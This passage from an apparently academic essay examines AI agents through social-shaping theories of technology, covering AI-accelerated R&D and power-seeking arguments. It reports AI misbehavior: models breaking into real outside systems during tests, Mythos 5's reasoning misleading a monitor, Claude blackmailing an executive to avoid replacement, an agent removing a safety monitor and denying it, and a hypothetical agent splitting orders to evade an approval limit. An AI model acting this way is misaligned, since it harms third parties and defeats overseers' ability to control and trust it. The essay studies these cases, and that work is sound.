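Researchers can also miss a tendency because nobody has thought to test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch cheating. No one knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. Akrich's method has an advantage here, because users put a product into situations its testers never imagined. Grok's users found its new instruction without a benchmark. Users are less likely to find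 a tendency that shows up once in a thousand tasks, or one that the model's own account conceals.

Learned systems thus still have scripts, but researchers can no longer infer them from the designers' choices with much confidence. They have to measure inscription and script separately, the first from the training records and the second from the model's behavior. The gap between them is also more worth studying than either alone, because it shows how much control the developers had.

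### Who counts as the author

Akrich could trace the assumption behind the solar kit's plugs to the French designers who chose them, but nobody at Google chose the model's silence. The people who wrote the training text had no say in how Google used it, although one could attribute the silence to them because the model learned from them how to describe an honest attempt. Their text also doesn't explain why the silence grew in one training run and not in another that presumably started from much the same text.

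Timaite and Castelle warn that naming the model as the author can shift blame away from its developer. Doing so also leaves out the penalty that made the difference, which the engineers wrote. They did not intend its effect, but they were able to discover it and stop. Now that Google has published the figures, a company that applied the same penalty could hardly call the result an accident.

Designers can therefore control a behavior they did not intend, as with the door closer that kept out Latour's grandmother. For learned behavior, control is the more useful test of authorship. The author by this test is usually the company that trained the model, because it holds the training records and can run the comparisons. The standard is demanding for a small firm, but few small firms train large models from scratch.

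Control can also be divided. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the new Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the model, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. If a shop's chatbot insults a customer, the cause might be the training, the shop's system prompt or the customer's request. Investigators can change one of these at a time and see whether the insults stop.

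Fine-tuning by customers makes blame harder to divide. If a business trains a model on its own code without noticing that the code is full of security holes, the model might start answering unrelated questions differently. Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning would show whether the business introduced the behavior. It would not settle how much the business is to blame, because the developer sold a model in which fine-tuning on code could have such wide effects, and was better placed to know this.

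## What agents have been observed to do to their own development and surroundings

AI companies now use their existing models to help build the next ones, so the software that trains a model may be partly the work of an earlier model. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that agents break social-shaping theories, because it concerns an artifact's influence on its own development. But that influence can take three forms. It is delegated when a company that sells coding agents asks one to write software for training its successor. It is a side effect when the agent's ordinary repairs to online shops end up in the successor's training data, without the company or the agent aiming at that. It is planned when the agent, without being asked, alters the training software because it expects the change to pass on its own habits.

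Most of the cases observers have recorded so far involve work that people delegated to agents. These cases are also the easiest to count, because companies keep records of the work they delegate.

### Building the next model

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In the best-known result, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

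IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No task reached full autonomy, but AI at least "collaborated", the level below leading, in over 90% of the work.

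A modest change in what agents do could produce this striking rise, because the figure measures the share of tasks above a cutoff. If an engineer no longer has to correct an agent halfway through a task, the task may move from "collaborates" to "leads" even though the agent does only slightly more. Claude, the product under study, also rated the tasks. Engineers could check its ratings by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

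The figures on oversight are at least as relevant to social-shaping theories. At Whisper, the music company that Seaver studied, a change to the software passed through a series of people who could reject it. At Anthropic, software does most of the checking for dangerous behavior. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that a live monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors read transcripts afterwards and flag about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to a person. People designed the monitors and decided what counts as dangerous, but they judge very few individual cases. The figures don't cover work that engineers reject because it is poor or pointless, and those rejections would be better evidence of who is steering the research.

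Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic reported a share of 80% in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and its October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. Reading these figures as shares of the research would overstate Claude's influence on its successors. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they were doing eight times as much research. If research output rose with the square root of the code, for example, it would be about 2.8 times as high. All of the standard economic models Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That result assumes that the new code is as good and as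 concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

OpenAI measures its agents' work by tasks finished rather than code written. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that a person had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

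The trend in the success rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also have started assigning harder tasks, in which case the rate would understate how much the agents improved. Giving each new model the same set of old tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in the choice of tasks.

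In all these figures, people set the goals, and agents decided much of how to reach them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division in about 400,000 of its customers' coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

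Agents may be starting to influence what research is done as well as how it is done. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Whoever makes enough of these choices influences the direction of a project, even if someone else chose its topic.

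### How much faster the work goes

METR's assessment at Anthropic directly addresses whether the models improve any faster as a result, which none of these measures shows. It estimated that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had about doubled. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, over 11 weeks a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

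Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that unreleased internal models rule this out. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It takes donations but no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected to find a substantial speedup. Readers still can't check the case in full because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

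How much of the speedup AI itself caused is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also use computing power to try out ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

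$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles the labor and nothing else changes, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If the company doubles the computing power too, progress is twice as fast, and less than half of the gain comes from the labor alone. Tadepalli accordingly puts AI's share below 50%.

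This is a good objection to the 80% figure, but it rests more on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy than on what the excess purchases were. It also changes who is responsible for the acceleration more than how fast it is. An executive has to approve a purchase of computing power, and a government can limit one, so if compute accounts for a larger share of the acceleration, more of it depends on decisions that social-shaping theorists know how to study. Tadepalli similarly concludes that the result favors regulations restricting compute for research.

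Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's separate early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that review. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

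In September, while METR was collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but Anthropic sped up. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, presumably because one that slows down alone will fall behind. Such rivalry between firms is a familiar social cause, even if a technological determinist might see all this as proof that nobody is in charge.

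Social-shaping theories can therefore describe delegated influence fairly well. ANT has a term for it, and SCOT can treat the company that sets the goals as the relevant social group. But when a company delegates thousands of small choices about method, those choices may determine which options it has left, much as Lee's laboratories imported other people's choices with every algorithm. Neither theory offers a way to tell when delegation has gone that far.

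### Side effects on later models

A model can also affect later ones when its output becomes their training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The sequences contained no mention of owls, and filtering them for hidden references did not prevent the effect. It largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models.

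The experiment shows convincingly that habits can pass from one model to the next in this way, but not how often this happens among commercial models. Only someone with the training data could find that out. The conditions for it are common, though, because companies train models on other models' output and usually build them in families.

Agents also influence which software other people use. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that did not call for a particular language, and the models chose Python for 90–97% of the standard test problems. They used Python more than any other language even when starting projects that it did not suit. In 83% of those projects, models used a language they had not recommended when asked. If programmers accept these choices, later models will have more Python to learn from. The models tested are now old. The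 study also did not follow what programmers did, so the feedback into later models is a guess, as the feedback was in the case of Bucher's Facebook users.

Side effects of this kind don't require an agent to want anything. Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it available for some extra months, and Google's misplaced penalty produced a model that mentioned fewer of its shortcuts, though neither model aimed at the result. ANT handles such cases easily because it counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, including the numbers in the owl experiment. SCOT has more trouble because no group can attach a meaning to an influence that nobody has noticed.

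### Break-ins during security tests

Agents have also acted outside the setting their developers intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. All four happened in security exercises built by the same partner. The instructions gave the model a fictional target with a hidden piece of information to find and said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

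| Model | What it did | How it described its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | A simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | A copy of the whole internet, until it concluded otherwise |
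| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has yet to study this case in depth |

Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. But Anthropic relied partly on the same family of models it was investigating, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth case. METR has begun an independent investigation.

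Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. So the aim was delegated, but nobody had delegated the break-ins that the models planned to achieve it. The theories can describe the exercise as "delegation" and the faulty setup as an "unintended consequence", but neither term quite describes an agent that spends many hours working out how to get into a stranger's database.

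The case also shows why researchers should not rely on an agent's own account of its reasons. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. By then, its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

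Mythos 5's written reasoning also influenced oversight of the model, though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Mythos 5 was addressing a monitor. When Anthropic later showed the transcript to one of its monitors meant to catch such behavior, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation was persuasive. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

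Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is rightly cautious about these numbers, because the simulation software was designed to provoke bad behavior and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's misbehavior, but one comparison suggests that a learned tendency to cheat contributed. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic controls how much its training rewards cheating,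 so people can influence that part of the behavior. The company has also added tests and training meant to prevent a repeat. Mythos 5's misbehavior has therefore affected its successors, although people decided what to change.

### The blackmail test of 2025

The best-known evidence of agents planning to influence their own future comes from a staged test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had models manage email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so nearly as often. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared.

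People disagree about whether this shows a motive. The *Thesis Eleven* article on power-seeking chatbots attributes it only to imitation of human writing, and blackmail is indeed a natural next scene in a story that introduces an affair and a deadline. Lynch and colleagues' comparison partly answers this objection. The model's threats depended on whether it had something to lose, as one would expect if it chose steps for their effects. But a model that was imitating a threatened employee well would show the same pattern.

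In a separate version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggested that the model was not only acting out a story, since it should then have had no reason to hold back when it recognized one. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations, by contrast, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that their surroundings were fake. Both results sort the runs by what a model wrote about its own beliefs, and the Mythos 5 case shows that this can be weak evidence of what it believes.

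The dispute over motive matters less for prediction than for blame. A company that plans to put an agent in charge of its email needs to know under what conditions the agent makes threats, and the test was useful for that. The test is weak evidence that artifacts plan their own survival, because the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and no real model's future was at stake. None of the four real incidents involved a model trying to preserve itself. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it may come closer, but that depends on whether it removed the monitor to escape supervision or because the monitor was in the way of its task.

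If planned influence does turn up in ordinary use, neither SCOT nor ANT could explain it without adding the agent's own aims.

### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where some effects do not come from any one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which social psychologists have described in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to call for help. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents chat as a group or criticize each other's work did not reliably help.

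This is close to an ideal case for relational agency. The same kind of model behaves worse in one arrangement than in another, so someone who tested it alone would overestimate the team's safety. The remedy is also organizational, and a manager could apply it without retraining anything. The unsafe behavior was a side effect of how people divided the work, so a theory of technology does not need to assume the team had intentions of its own.

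*Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people. In four simulated settings with shared resources, the group as a whole did worse when each user had a separate agent than when a single agent served everyone. Fisheries have the same problem, since each boat can follow its owner's instructions and still contribute to overfishing. People choose the arrangement with agents too, but each person who buys one is deciding only about their own errands, and the supplier has a commercial reason to sell one to each customer.

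Researchers built the settings in both studies, so neither study shows how large these effects are in offices or markets. They do suggest that the two problems need different remedies. An employer can name a safety lead for a team of agents it owns, but agents that belong to thousands of households have no common employer. A regulator, or a company that supplied most of them, would have to set rules for how they share anything.

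## Goal-directed and relational models of agency in AI risk reasoning

Writers on AI risk more often use a goal-directed model of agency than a relational one. In a goal-directed model, an agent chooses actions because of their expected effect on some outcome. A relational model explains behavior by the arrangement of people and things. Naming a safety lead is a relational remedy because it can change how a team of agents behaves without changing any agent's goal. The two models draw attention to different dangers. Before using the goal-directed model, people need a way to tell which systems it fits.

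### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

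Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts choosing left. Experiments like this can also separate a goal from a means. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice.

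A thermostat fails the test for agency because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They conclude that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This conclusion is very helpful to social-shaping theorists because it locates the thermostat's purposes in the people who made it.

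A coding agent, by contrast, can pass the test without retraining, because it can read about a change in its input text. Suppose a user asks it to archive old customer records, but an administrator has swapped two commands so that "archive" now deletes files and "remove" archives them. If the agent reads about the swap in the shop's documentation, it can use "remove" instead. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally fails the test once training ends, because it is frozen. That conclusion applies less well to a system that can read about a change than to one that has no way to find out about it.

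Someone could object that the agent's policy never changed, because its rule was always to use whichever command archives files. Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which variables a researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a decision, its direct effects will look like decisions. For example, a diagram that omits a manager's order to clear old records may make the deletion look like the agent's own choice. This is close to Barad's point that an evaluator has to draw a boundary around an agent, but once researchers have drawn it, they can run the experiment and get a definite answer.

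Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticize a measure of how well a system's behavior fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a certain goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If there is cheese, the mouse may be after that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

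Most coding tasks won't reveal whether an agent is pursuing working code or a passing test. But a researcher can build a task with a faulty test, where the two goals call for different actions. Measuring how well each goal fits the agent's actions is then enough to tell them apart. The owner of a shop needs to know what the agent will do when conditions change, and doesn't need a final answer about its one true goal.

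Other researchers try to separate an agent's willingness from its ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate a model's abilities from parts of a task and then check how fully it uses them on the whole task. A model that could take many measurements to get an accurate answer but takes only one is capable but not very goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behavior in altered surroundings and with several goals, and also examines its internal states.

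### Why an agent might seek power

Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of its behavior. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent can usually do more toward its goal if it is still running than if it has been switched off, whether the goal is curing a disease or managing a shop. Money and computing power are also useful for many goals.

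*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) applies this reasoning to systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. They engage in agentic planning, making and carrying out plans toward objectives by using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning the models they plan with represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

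Thermostats and forest fires don't plan. The Go program AlphaGo does, but it models only the game board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A program that merely writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner, because it isn't choosing its output to make the business succeed. For Carlsmith, a system counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behavior about as well as it predicts the behavior of a person arranging a trip, whatever the system's internal mechanism.

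By that standard, current coding agents plan. It is harder to establish whether they are strategically aware, because an agent may be able to describe the consequences of being shut down without using that knowledge to choose its next step. Carlsmith thought in 2022 that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. The distinction matters because a power-seeking planner might try to stop people from fixing the problem after something goes wrong, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but offers no such opposition.

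Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a toy case, an agent can accept shutdown, or it can stay on and settle permanently in any one of *k* other end states. A reward function gives each end state a number, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. The reward function is unknown, but each reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and no two are equal.

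One of the *k* + 1 end states must then have the highest reward, and each is equally likely to be that one. Shutdown is best with probability 1/(*k* + 1), so

$$P(\text{staying on is optimal}) = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If staying on leaves three end states within reach, the probability is 3/4. If it leaves 99, the probability is 99%.

The theorem holds without random rewards. For example, if a reward function gives 3 to shutdown and 2, 1 and 0 to the other end states, the agent should accept shutdown. There are 24 ways to arrange these four rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18, which is again three-quarters. Turner and colleagues prove for a much larger class of environments that at least as many arrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. They define power as the ability to achieve a range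 of goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3.

The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a finite environment it can observe fully, and that shutdown is a single permanent state. Real agents rarely behave optimally. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, whereas developers try to select some goals and avoid others, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Under the paper's own simplifying assumptions, most of those goals still lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is a better basis for prediction, but training may usually produce goals outside that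 majority.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that discussions of Bostrom's thesis conflate three claims of very different strength. Thorstad illustrates the differences with a comparison to money.

| Claim | What it says about power | The same claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Power would help agents with many different goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
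| Goal pursuit | Many agents will probably try to get power | Most people try to earn some |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many agents will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Most people would seize control of the world to get more |

Almost everyone accepts the first two claims about money and rejects the third. People have other values, so they don't rob a bank whenever they could get away with it. An argument that AI will disempower humanity requires the third claim to be true of power. The theorem concerns an agent's ability to achieve its goals, and an agent could want that ability to save whales.

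Thorstad also shows how much the theorem depends on the way states are counted. Suppose a designer replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 end states and the rest of the world has three, then under the toy formula the agent has only a 3/100 chance of staying out of Dreamland. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Thorstad finds the second conclusion appealing, and it is surely right, since a sophisticated agent would probably treat the 97 harmless states as much the same.

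The same objection applies to counting goals. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the person's values so that they favor a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to have grown up a criminal. That likelihood depends on how people come to have their values, and the theorem doesn't describe how an agent learns.

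This is a convincing objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's argument that trained models are unlikely to have terrible goals is less convincing. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task, as Anthropic's break-ins showed. An agent can also understand a moral limit but give it too little weight.

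The philosopher Gallow examines Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. In Thorstad's summary of the results, such an agent may tend to favor keeping its options open, but disempowering people might close some options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Evaluating the thesis therefore requires information about what a particular kind of training produces, and much of that information comes from records of how companies train their models. The *Thesis Eleven* account of power-seeking chatbots avoids this problem by leaving goals out of the definition, but it then can't be used to predict what an agent will do when someone obstructs it.

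### Models as cultural and social technologies

A different view is that it is a mistake to look for goals in language models. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses a great deal of information about production into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing the details. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's output.

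Farrell and colleagues think people see agents in language models because stories have always passed on information through invented characters. They call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In their view, talk of superintelligent agents distracts from who will profit from the models and who will lose work. They point out that societies developed editors and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking, through sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries. They say language models are no more agents than library card catalogs are, though they allow that some future system might be more like an intelligent agent.

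The comparison with a library catalog fits a model on its own better than a model in a harness. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models when they get new evidence, and design new goals. Unlike a library catalog, which does none of this, a coding agent does part of it during a single task when it runs a test, reads the error and changes its plan, although a person usually supplied its main goal.

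Something can also be both a social technology and an agent. Kenton and colleagues' profit-maximizing firm passes their test for agency, and firms are clearly social institutions. Comparing models to social technologies also doesn't imply that the models are safe. Farrell and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis, before which central banks had reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Their article is most useful for finding harms that come from what a widely used system leaves out, which someone looking for a scheming machine would probably miss.

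### Whether institutions can control agents

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that people and institutions can keep under control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group that expects much more powerful AI, quotes their essay at length. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important quantity is power, the ability to modify one's environment, not intelligence. They favor controls such as audits before a company deploys a system and monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong.

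Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write an email often can't tell whether the request is part of a scam, so training it to refuse will block honest users and still miss some criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the security principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. A shop that followed it would deny a coding agent permission to delete customer records, so the agent couldn't delete them whatever its goals were. They credit alignment with reducing harmful output, but they don't want to rely on it.

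The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable early on, and that they might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that they would hold against a capable planner with hostile goals. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Intelligence agencies check their own employees' loyalty however good their computer security is, and the AI Futures Project thinks that developers likewise need to know what a very capable agent is trying to do.

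The analogy explains well why an agent's goals could matter as much as its permissions. It assumes that agents are hostile, which Thorstad says nobody has established, but an agent doesn't have to be hostile to look for a way around a control. Anthropic's break-ins give each group some support. Correct network settings would have prevented them, but Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled a monitor, the kind of failure that worries the AI Futures Project. Organizations that use agents would be wise to restrict the agents' access and test their goals.

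Members of the two groups published a joint article in November 2025 on their points of agreement. They wrote that alignment is unsolved, and that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems far more capable than those that existed then. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't claim that ordinary security would let institutions control any conceivable agent.

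### Danger without a power-seeking agent

Some writers combine the two models. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single program has the goal of increasing earnings, but together they form a system that plans toward it, so someone who inspected the programs one at a time could conclude that the company had no agent.

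Kenton and colleagues find a similar problem in a common design for reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the action that the critic rates highest. A researcher who models only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. Modeling both parts as agents, or the whole system as a single agent, avoids this mistake.

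"Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory", a 2025 position paper, generalizes the point, arguing that researchers who study models singly will underestimate both their abilities and their risks, because some abilities emerge only when agents interact with one another, with people and with their surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly recommend simulating many agents together and studying how goal-directed behavior emerges, instead of starting with goals inside each agent. Both proposals keep the idea of a goal but allow a group to have one.

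Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further in their 2025 work on gradual disempowerment, describing a danger that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, has less financial reason to listen to citizens who no longer earn wages. People as a whole may lose influence even if each employer or official has a sensible local reason for adopting AI.

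This mechanism is plausible, but so far it is supported by argument rather than measurement. Institutions also serve people for reasons other than depending on their work. Many governments pay pensions to people who no longer work, because of elections, law and a sense of obligation. It is unclear how well those protections would last if most voters no longer worked. Social scientists could look for early evidence in countries that live mainly on oil revenue, where governments already depend less on taxing their citizens.

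### A thousand shops with the same agent

An example can show what each model leaves out. Suppose a thousand online shops buy agents from one supplier to set prices and order stock. Each agent's goal is to increase its own shop's profit, and each shop's owner must approve any order above $5,000.

The goal-directed model predicts that an agent may get around a spending limit above which orders need the owner's approval. If a $12,000 order would be profitable and the owner is slow to reply, the agent could place three $4,000 orders instead. Someone who described only the people, the software and the rule would probably expect the limit to restrain the agent as a speed bump slows drivers. The relational model can describe the split orders afterwards, but it gives no reason to expect them unless it includes the agent's goal.

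Meanwhile, prices might rise across all the shops because each agent responds to the others' prices. The agents may settle on high prices without being told to collude, as pricing software did in Germany's gasoline market. Owners who have stopped setting prices themselves may also lose the knowledge needed to overrule an agent. An evaluator who tested one agent alone would find it doing what its owner asked. An evaluator using the relational model would look at the other 999 shops, the common supplier and whether the owners are losing their pricing skills.

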